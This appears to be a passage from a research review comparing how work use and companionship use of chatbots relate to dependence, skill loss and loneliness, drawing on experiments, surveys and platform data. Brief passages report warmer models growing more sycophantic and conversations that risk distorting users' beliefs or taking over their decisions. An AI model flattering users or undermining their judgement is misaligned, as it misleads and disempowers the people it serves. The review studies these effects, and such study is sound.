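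Wen and colleagues adapted their dependence scale from one for smartphone addiction, with items on anxiety when AI is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. It therefore measures emotional dependence and problematic use more than practical reliance. They also measured dependence and confidence only once, so they can't show whether using AI at work increased dependence or affected confidence. Insecure employees may have been more likely to rely on AI in the first place.

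### From chat to agents

An agent is an AI program that carries out a whole task, such as building a feature across several files of code, while a chatbot only answers questions about it. If the mechanisms are right, agents should strengthen them, because tasks take even less time with an agent and leave the user less to practise. METR links its difficulties in 2025 to the spread of such tools among developers. Shen and Tamkin, whose participants used only a chat assistant, expect agents to reduce learning more, because writing a question for a chat assistant takes some thought.

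Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this by having 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half got an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest got a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced more accurate code in less time but did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Agent users realised their understanding was weaker but still preferred the agent.

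The students then had to add features without the agent, using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started with more complete code, and they fell behind only when the researchers adjusted for that head start. They should have struggled if poor understanding made agents hard to give up. A worker who loses her agent keeps the code it has written, so at first she may be no worse off than a colleague who wrote everything by hand. She is more likely to have trouble later, when she has to change something she never understood.

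How much a developer would lose by giving up agents also depends on what we measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that the number of code changes they submitted rose by 40% with autocomplete and by 180% by the time they were using autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50%. Agents probably deepen practical reliance, but by less than the rise in code changes suggests. Nobody has yet followed chat users and agent users long enough to compare them.

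### The calculator objection

The main objection is that relying on a tool that works isn't harmful. Most people can no longer do long division quickly, and few of them mind. The Korean participants compared losing their chatbots to losing a dishwasher, a car or Microsoft Word. Oh and colleagues largely agree, and see the disruption as a sign that work has adapted to new infrastructure rather than as a loss of skill. But their participants also said they understood their work better and took more pride in it when they did it themselves, benefits that a count of minutes would not include.

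Counted in minutes, the analyst's case favours the objection. If *p* is the share of reports that she has to write without AI, her average time per report is

40(1 − *p*) + 75*p* = 40 + 35*p* minutes.

This stays below her original 60 as long as *p* is less than 20/35, or about 57%. Even with rusty skills, she would still be better off than before if she lost the tool for half her reports.

That makes outages a weak reply to the objection for most jobs, though they do happen. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same evening, and Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counts more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. Simultaneous failures are worse than the usual kind because people can't simply switch to another service. But ChatGPT's record has been improving. The typical daily number of user reports about it fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to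 1,166 in April 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

Complaints about outages measure annoyance, and nobody seems to have measured the work lost. Interviews can at least illustrate what an outage feels like. In *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation*, Petrova (2026) describes a French study of 45 young daily users, published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*. One of them felt "completely paralyzed" when ChatGPT went down while they needed it for a work project.

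A better reply is that chatbots make errors their users don't detect. A calculator does a narrow job and gets it right, whereas a chatbot can put a wrong figure in an otherwise excellent report. If one report in thirty contained an error that took ten hours to fix (these numbers are also invented), errors would take up an average of 20 minutes of the analyst's time per report, which is all the time she saved. The experiments on skill don't show how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct answers to the fraction problems, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant could produce correct code for both tasks. They measured the effects of a tool that works, so any harm from errors would add to the effects they found.

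Researchers have come closest to measuring the loss of the ability to check. The programmers who learned Trio with AI were worst at debugging, and the students with agents understood less of their own code. But both groups failed to learn something new, and none of these experiments shows that experienced workers lose an ability they already had. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of that risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies, but those doctors used a specialised medical AI, not a chatbot.

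Liu and colleagues also respond to the calculator comparison, arguing that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if they never work one out by hand again. This argument applies mainly to people who are still learning. An accountant who mastered fractions at school loses little by delegating them, but a trainee programmer who has never had to find a bug will struggle to check an agent's work.

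## The case that lonely and companionship users are more at risk

The best argument that lonely people and companionship users are at greater risk starts from the fact that loneliness can return after a chatbot eases it, whereas a work task such as writing a report is over once it's finished. Someone who feels better after an hour with a chatbot may well feel lonely again the next day, and the conversation can ease loneliness without giving them anyone to call when that happens. If the hour also replaces time with a friend, the friend may call less often, and the person then needs the chatbot more than before.

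Suppose a man wants company five evenings a week but sees friends on only three. If he talks to a chatbot on the other two, giving it up would leave him alone on those two evenings, as before. But if he finds the chatbot easier and turns his friends down until they invite him only once a week, he would spend four evenings with it and be alone on all four if he gave it up. The analyst who needed 75 minutes for a report after a year of delegating had also become worse off without the chatbot than she was before using it. She could recover her speed by practising, but he would need his friends to start inviting him again.

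It is less clear why time with a chatbot would satisfy people for a shorter period than time with a friend. Yutong Zhang, who studies AI companions at Stanford, calls a chatbot's company a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). One possible reason, from the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that chatbots tend to agree and affirm, which removes the risk of opening up to someone. A friend may be bored or hurt, or want something in return.

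If the argument is right, lonely people should use chatbots more than others do and spend less time with people as a result. Personal conversation should also make people more dependent on a chatbot than impersonal conversation does. This last prediction is the easiest to test by experiment.

### Four weeks with warm and cold models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They described it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race, and had them talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished, compared with about four in ten in the ChatGPT trial.

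Half the participants, selected at random, chose from 25 emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships. The other half chose from 25 questions about UK policy, and the model argued in favour of the policy. The model's warmth and whether it remembered earlier conversations were also randomly assigned, but these made little difference to most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They found the pattern using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one businesslike. Adding it produces jokes, apparent feelings, claims of lived experience and interest in the user, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting the vector at full or half strength,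 or leaving it out. An instruction to be friendly would have been easier to write, but a participant could undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

Participants gave most ratings on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher or lower the average rating was over the month, except for future intentions, which were rated at the end of the month.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold model | Emotional rather than political topics |
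|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Sadness that the week's chats are over | +6.04 | No rise reported |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Helpfulness of the model | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |

Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as warmth did. The gap in reliance between emotional and political topics also grew, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, which is consistent with confiding in a chatbot becoming a habit.

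Sadness at the end of the week's chats is closer to emotional dependence than the reliance score is, and only warmth had a reported effect on it. So the topic seems to have affected how much people wanted to bring their problems to the model and use what it told them, while the model's warmth seems to have affected how sad they were when the chats stopped. Companion chatbots usually combine a warm manner with personal topics.

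Attachment was highest at the half dose of warmth, and the full dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model would be at 0.28 of a full dose, so the versions that people grew attached to were not much warmer than ordinary products. In the researchers' separate tests, sycophancy rose steadily with the dose, so some of warmth's effects may come from the model agreeing with people.

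### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may get little pleasure from the tenth cigarette of the day and still want it.

Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this split. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Yet sadness at the end of each week rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster among people with warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. That is a sensible time to measure distress at separation, but the trend depends heavily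 on that week's answers.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the model had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

The sorting uses the direction of each trend and ignores its size, so someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly is in the same group as someone who had come to dread the last day. The 23% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of people who became dependent within a month. The study also measured wanting with a single question about sadness. A crude measure can still support a comparison between groups if it is equally crude for all of them.

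For that comparison, Kirk and colleagues used the number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology:

1 / (risk among exposed people − risk among unexposed people).

One extra person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who discussed emotional instead of political topics, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). The figure for warm models was also 23. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who had neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points. The tests were one-sided, which makes an increase easier to find, but the combined result was strong enough (p = 0.002) that this hardly matters.

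### Political talk is not work

The trial also contains evidence for the opposing view. People grew to like the colder models more, and their ratings of helpfulness stayed fairly steady over the month whether the model was warm or cold. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by about 0.28 points per session relative to political ones. If people come back because a chatbot is useful, they may keep using a plain, competent assistant for longer. But people can grow fond of a tool without being upset to lose it, and sadness at parting rose more slowly with the colder models.

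Participants in the trial did not choose between personal and impersonal topics, which is a major strength for judging whether work use or companionship use creates more dependence. The impersonal topics led to less reliance, whereas the first version of the ChatGPT trial had suggested the opposite for heavy users. This is evidence against the idea that impersonal conversation in itself makes people dependent.

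This is weaker evidence against the idea that work use leads to dependence. Neither debating rail fares with a chatbot nor the ChatGPT trial's impersonal prompts resembled work, so the mechanisms that make work users reliant could not operate in either group.

The reliance score is also easier to raise with emotional topics. It combines answers to two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who talks about insomnia can try a suggestion the same night, while someone who talks about the voting age has little to act on. Some of the 8.61 points may therefore come from emotional conversations offering more advice that people can use. That probably doesn't explain all of them, because answers to the two statements were closely correlated (0.69), and emotional topics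 also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship later.

The trial also did not compare lonely people with others. It can show that personal conversation is riskier than policy debate for the average British adult, but lonely people may respond differently.

The trial offers little support for the view that chatbots displace people. Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But compared with a separate sample who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group looked no different and the political group looked better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, although people were not randomly assigned to the two samples.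 In any case, ten minutes a day with a chatbot is unlikely to replace time with friends.

### Whether the loneliness comes first

Testing the displacement argument requires longer studies of people who choose for themselves how to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people from the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the four months before each survey.

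Folk and Dunn measured loneliness both with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader, more stable measure of social connection. Their results depend on which measure they used.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social use four months later? | Did social use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
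| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

People who felt lonely or disconnected tended to use chatbots more afterwards, whichever way the researchers asked about those feelings. But the evidence that chatbots leave people lonelier depends on a single question. Answers to one question are noisy, and a broader measure should normally be better at detecting a real change, but it may be too stable to show one within four months. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

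The researchers did check for some factors that might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Major life events such as moving house, a breakup or having a child were not followed by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain why lonely people used chatbots more. Other shared causes remain possible. Social use also included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people would regard as practical. Neither question about loneliness measures dependence, so a respondent could become lonelier and still be quite able to stop using the chatbot.

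*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) measured dependence directly in a survey of 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of about 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. The share who met the study's standard for AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%. Dependence here meant excessive use with a tendency towards addiction, which is close to problematic use.

Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each person's dependence and distress in autumn from their levels of both in spring. Adolescents who were more anxious or depressed in spring went on to become more dependent, but spring dependence did not predict a later increase in distress. So distress seems to come first, although with only two surveys a third factor could still explain both.

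The researchers also asked why the adolescents used AI. Wanting to escape problems and wanting social contact each helped explain the link between distress and later dependence, while wanting entertainment or practical help did not. A later study, *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, also gives escape and social motives a crucial role.

The analysis tested whether practical motives explain the link between distress and dependence, which doesn't establish whether practical use is safe. For practical motives to explain the link, distress would have to make adolescents want more practical help, and there is little reason to expect that. A cheerful, ambitious student could become dependent by using AI for all her homework without affecting the result. Huang and colleagues also collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when AI for a 13-year-old mostly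 meant voice assistants and much simpler chatbots that could not have written the homework. Anxiety and depression often accompany loneliness, but they are not the same thing.

Newer surveys also find that mental health differs by what people use AI for. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults in which people who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while people who used it for learning were less depressed, anxious and lonely. Using AI for emotional support was linked to loneliness only among young men. The study did not follow people over time, so it can't show whether the AI use or the difference in mental health came first.

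### Character.AI users, then and a year later

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States and analysed conversations that 237 of them shared. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

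Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, but the link was weak. Most people with few close contacts did not name it, and network size, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the site together accounted for about 3% of the variation in who did.

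Users who said they came to chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being (β = −0.48), on a measure that includes loneliness, mood and satisfaction with life. The association was also negative when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from users' own descriptions or from their conversations. It was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves, but only when companionship use was measured by stated purpose. With the other two measures, they found no significant difference by intensity, or by disclosure where they could test for it.

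Intensive use by itself went with higher well-being. The study's intensity score counts pride in using chatbots as well as frequency, so it partly measures enthusiasm. Still, the results for people with few friends are surprising. In the model that combines intensity with the size of a person's close network, the coefficients are 0.25 for intensity and −0.11 for the interaction between the two. With both in standard deviations from the average, the slope of well-being on intensity is

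0.25 − 0.11 × network size.

For someone with a network one standard deviation smaller than average, the association between intensive use and well-being is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. For someone with a network one standard deviation larger, it is 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14. Intensive use went with higher well-being in both cases, but more strongly for the person with fewer friends. Zhang and colleagues interpret the interaction as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship, which is equally consistent with the numbers. The numbers are harder to reconcile with Stanford HAI's summary that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being.

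Companionship use, by contrast, went with about equally low well-being whether people had many friends or few, and a further test ruled out all but a small difference. So in this sample, companionship use did not make up for a lack of friends, but users with few friends didn't seem to suffer from it more than others.

All of this comes from a single survey, and unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for companionship. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contacted the original 1,182 users again after about a year. Only 439 answered, largely because most of the original group had left the recruitment site. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the follow-up probably missed some of the users who matter most to this question.

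How people used the chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once Zhang and colleagues had adjusted for their starting well-being and their later use. What they did find was a possible route through human contact. People who used the chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (β = 0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about

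−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use was associated, through less time with other people, with a fall in well-being of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Even this small figure may overstate the effect of displacement. The researchers measured time with other people only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatting led users to see less of their friends or the other way round.

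The follow-up also gives a rough measure of how hard Character.AI is to leave. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely as others to have stayed (odds ratio 1.03), while more intensive users were much more likely to have stayed (odds ratio 1.95 per standard deviation). But those who came for companionship later became more intensive users, so purpose may still matter indirectly, by leading to heavier use.

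### Chatbots can relieve loneliness

Experiments on loneliness itself give a more favourable picture of companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI companion with other ways of spending the time. To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* describes one comparison in which participants spent 15 minutes talking to a person, talking to an AI companion, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 19 percentage points after talking to a person and 20 after talking to the companion, but did not fall after watching YouTube or doing nothing. People had expected the companion to help less than it did.

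Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues lasted a week. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, daily use eased loneliness throughout the week, but the relief was temporary unless people kept using the companion, and lonelier people gained more. The relief helps lonely people, but it also fits the argument about dependence. If it ends when the conversations stop, and is greatest for the loneliest, then they have the most to lose by stopping. Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger interviewed about the research, describes the effect as "momentary relief from loneliness."

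Some evidence suggests that relief from loneliness can last longer. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely college students in China who used Replika and were less lonely after one, three and five months. If a chatbot's company always made people want human company more, that effect should have appeared within five months.

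In De Freitas and colleagues' study, a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot reduced loneliness as much as one with a person. But when Li, Folk and colleagues compared daily conversations with a highly supportive chatbot and with a randomly chosen human peer, the peer reduced loneliness more (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). One reason may be that a stranger who texts every day can become a friend.

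A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness and still create dependence. People seldom have trouble giving up a remedy that doesn't help them. Trials showing that companion chatbots reduce loneliness are strong evidence against the claim that they always make lonely people lonelier, but they provide much less evidence about whether those people could stop using them.

### Replika against word games

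Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing that. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group felt a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third.

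This temporary rise could mean that talking to Replika reminded people of what they were missing, which roughly fits "the need returns". It could also be healthy if it led them to call a friend. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign of lasting effects either way.

The researchers also split the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable people, who were on average lonelier and had more mental health problems, and 47 less vulnerable people. The more vulnerable people reported no greater effect on their social lives. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so this is weak evidence that vulnerability makes no difference. People who wanted company at the start were more inclined to see Replika as humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good. Loneliness did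 not predict seeing Replika as humanlike.

Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group (22%) had carried on using it, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) from the Wordle group. A companion chatbot can't be irresistible if nearly four in five people drop it when the payments stop. Wordle is a demanding comparison, though, since millions of people play it daily without causing much concern. Six of the 14 were still using Replika at the time of the survey, and even a group this small would matter if its members were also the loneliest.

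Guingrich and Graziano also describe an experiment by Chandra and colleagues that comes closer to comparing companionship with ordinary use. For five weeks, 89 people used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This is some evidence against the view that confiding in a chatbot soon makes people dependent on it, and it suggests that the attachment Kirk and colleagues measured after four weeks need not turn into dependence by the fifth.

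In both experiments, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot whether or not they already wanted to. The man with five evenings to fill downloads a companion because he is lonely, and keeps it because it helps. He can talk to it for three hours a night, and his use doesn't have to end after five weeks, as it would in a study. Trials with ten-minute sessions can show that companionship use is fairly harmless for most people who try it, but they include few people like him.

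## The case that amount of use and personal traits matter more than purpose

A third view holds that people who use chatbots most and trust them most fare worst, whatever they talk about. On this view, an analyst who drafts every report with AI and a man who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night are both at risk because they use chatbots heavily, though they want different things from them. The revised paper on the four-week ChatGPT trial fits this view. In the trial, people who chose to chat more or trusted the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and topic had no significant effect.

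On this view, purpose adds little to predicting dependence once we know how much people use a chatbot and what they are like. Companionship users could still be more dependent on average than work users, but that would be because they chat for longer or were more anxious to begin with.

The argument also combines two explanations, and one could be true without the other. Time with a chatbot may itself make people dependent, or some people may be prone to dependence and use chatbots heavily as a result. Halving someone's use should help in the first case but might do little in the second.

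### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

The main evidence comes from the companion paper to the four-week trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. In it, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied how people use ChatGPT when nobody assigns them a topic. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion. Users who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day were permanently added to the heavy-use group. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users.

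To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model checked them for up to 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as the user expressing affection or ChatGPT using a pet name. The researchers ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations.

Every sign was more common among heavy users, and some, including pet names, were more than twice as common. But a small minority accounted for much of this. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

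Heavy use is therefore not enough to make someone emotionally involved with ChatGPT. A survey also suggests this. The 1,743 heavy users among its 4,076 respondents were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but the two groups gave broadly similar answers. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so the respondents may not be typical.

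Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. Most lines were flat or sloped down, while those for a small group rose. If long hours of use steadily increased these signs, more lines should have risen. However, people entered the study only after becoming heavy users, so the rise could have come earlier.

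Emotional signs are also not the same as dependence, since someone can wish ChatGPT good night and not miss it when it's gone. The link to dependence comes mainly from the trial, where emotional dependence and problematic use rose among participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues conclude that total time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they found.

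Purpose was still related to amount of use, though. Among the tenth of trial participants who spent the most time with the chatbot, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Among participants who could choose their own topics, small talk was the main category whose share grew as use increased. Similarly, in Kirk and colleagues' UK sample, heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought companionship or support from AI. Because amount and purpose are related, some of the apparent effect of amount may be an effect of purpose.

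### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer platform data confirm that signs of emotional dependence are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so the estimate covers some problematic use as well as emotional dependence. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. If they sent as many messages per person as everyone else, about one in five of their messages (0.03 / 0.15) would show the signs. The share would be lower if they sent more.

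Estimates of anything this rare are sensitive to small errors. If the true share were 0.10%, a classifier that caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other people would give a figure of about 0.15%, and a third of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. It also doesn't report how much the flagged people use ChatGPT or what for, so its figures show how rare the problem is but not whether amount of use matters more than purpose.

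In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe the most dependent users in more detail. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, again using a language model to read them, and rated signs of reliance from none to severe. A user rated moderate has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable, while a user rated severe can't get through the day without it.

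In one group of severe cases, people compulsively consulted Claude about medical, legal, parenting, work and relationship matters, all during the same period. Some asked whether to shower or eat first. These people are hard to classify as work users or companionship users, and their cases are the best support in the platform data for the idea that purpose is a poor guide to dependence.

The same study contains the strongest platform evidence against that idea. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs or takes over their value judgements and personal decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

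That measure differs from dependence and would miss much of it among work users. The analysis first filtered out purely technical conversations, so a programmer who had forgotten how to debug would hardly appear. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Because they rated each conversation separately, they could not compare people by how much they used Claude overall.

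### Why heavy use need not be the cause

People choose how much to use a chatbot. Someone who feels uneasy without it will open it more often, so dependence may increase use. Someone who sleeps badly has more hours to fill and may also feel worse, so a third factor may increase both use and dependence. Part of the link between them comes from the questionnaires, since scales of problematic use ask about excessive use.

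In a preliminary comparison of nearly 400,000 everyday conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, there was no clear sign that voice users became more emotional. They infer that the difference in everyday use arises because people who want emotional conversations choose voice. Such people may also choose to spend long hours with the chatbot, which the trial did not assign.

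The trial's data are consistent with socialising and ChatGPT use each influencing the other. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and socialising fell further among people who used it more (r = −0.217). The first correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use, and the second for about 5% of the variation in how socialising changed.

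Participants who started out less sociable tended to become more so, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when researchers measure again. Starting with little contact therefore doesn't by itself explain why heavy users lost contact with people. But a change during the study, such as a friend moving away in the second week, could still have left someone with less company and more time to use the chatbot.

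A common cause can also distort comparisons between purposes. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a chatbot for tasks and 1,000 use one for company. In each group, 200 people are anxious and score 4 on a five-point dependence scale, while the other 800 score 2. Neither purpose nor amount of use affects anyone's score.

Half of the anxious people are heavy users, among both task users and companionship users. Among those who aren't anxious, only 40 of the 800 task users are heavy users, because most task users in this group have just a few questions a day. Heavy use is more common among the 800 companionship users who aren't anxious, at 200, because their conversations run long.

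| Group | Anxious people (score 4) | Others (score 2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy task users | 100 | 40 | 3.43 |
| Heavy companionship users | 100 | 200 | 2.67 |
| Light task users | 100 | 760 | 2.23 |
| Light companionship users | 100 | 600 | 2.29 |

The 1,000 task users and the 1,000 companionship users have the same average dependence score, 2.4. Heavy task users appear to be the most dependent people in the study, and heavy users appear more dependent than light users whatever their purpose, but both patterns come entirely from which people are in each group.

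A researcher who measured anxiety could compare anxious people with each other and see that neither purpose nor amount of use made a difference. Adjusting only for amount of use would mean comparing heavy users with each other, which would make the purposes appear to differ. The early analyses of the four-week trial similarly controlled for time spent chatting, which participants had chosen after receiving their topics, and found less emotional dependence with personal topics than with open-ended ones. The example shows how such a result could be an artefact even in a randomised trial, but it doesn't prove that this one was.

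### Which traits go with dependence

In the first version of the trial paper, Fang and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of emotional dependence at the end of the trial was a person's dependence score after the first week (β = 0.76). Much of the difference between people was therefore already present by then. This fits the idea that some people are prone to dependence, although a week of chatting may already have affected them.

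Trust also predicted dependence, but trust in a chatbot comes partly from using it. Someone who has had a year of good answers has reason to trust it more, and a more dependent person may rate it more generously.

The evidence on attachment style is mixed. In the four-week trial, a tendency to become attached was associated with loneliness but did not predict dependence on the chatbot. Dagnino and colleagues found only three studies that measured dependence as an emotional bond. One linked it to anxious attachment, a style marked by fear of rejection, and two linked it to loneliness.

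The evidence on age is no clearer. Older participants in the four-week trial tended to become more dependent, while younger people in the study by Kirk and colleagues were more likely to have turned to AI for companionship or support. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), a survey of 20,847 people, found the strongest link between daily AI use and depression among those aged 45 to 64. In that group, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. These studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to single out one age group.

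The evidence for a link with distress is stronger. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that medical students who scored higher on AI dependence were also more anxious (r = 0.34), depressed (0.32) and stressed (0.28). The shared variance ranges from 8% to 12%. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) reports an association between dependence and social anxiety that was weaker among people with more social support. Both studies surveyed people only once.

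Studies that follow people over time differ on what comes first. Huang and colleagues surveyed Chinese adolescents and found that distress seemed to come before dependence. Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers found positive effects in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026).

*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026), a three-wave survey, found an indirect link between higher dependence scores and *lower* anxiety later. One possible reason is that the scores partly reflected active use of AI for studying. If so, some of the students who scored as dependent were just working hard.

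Personal traits can matter when people use chatbots for tasks as well as for companionship. According to *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, students with little confidence in their academic ability tended to be more stressed, expect more from AI and depend on it more. A student who hands her essays to ChatGPT because she doubts herself is using it for a task, but her self-doubt is a better guide to her risk of dependence than her purpose is.

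Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, suggests a useful way to describe such cases. Yan distinguishes between what people seek from a chatbot and how well they control their use, rather than placing them on a line from work to companionship. Use for either purpose can be frequent and harmless, or it can become compulsive. Nobody has tested this framework, and none of the 22 empirical studies Yan reviewed supported a firm causal conclusion. Sixteen gave little indication of which way the effects run, and six gave a moderate amount.

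Even if personal traits account for most chatbot dependence, purpose could still help identify people at risk. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning. Knowing only what these students used AI for could have helped someone guess which of them were depressed.

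### Dependent but not lonely

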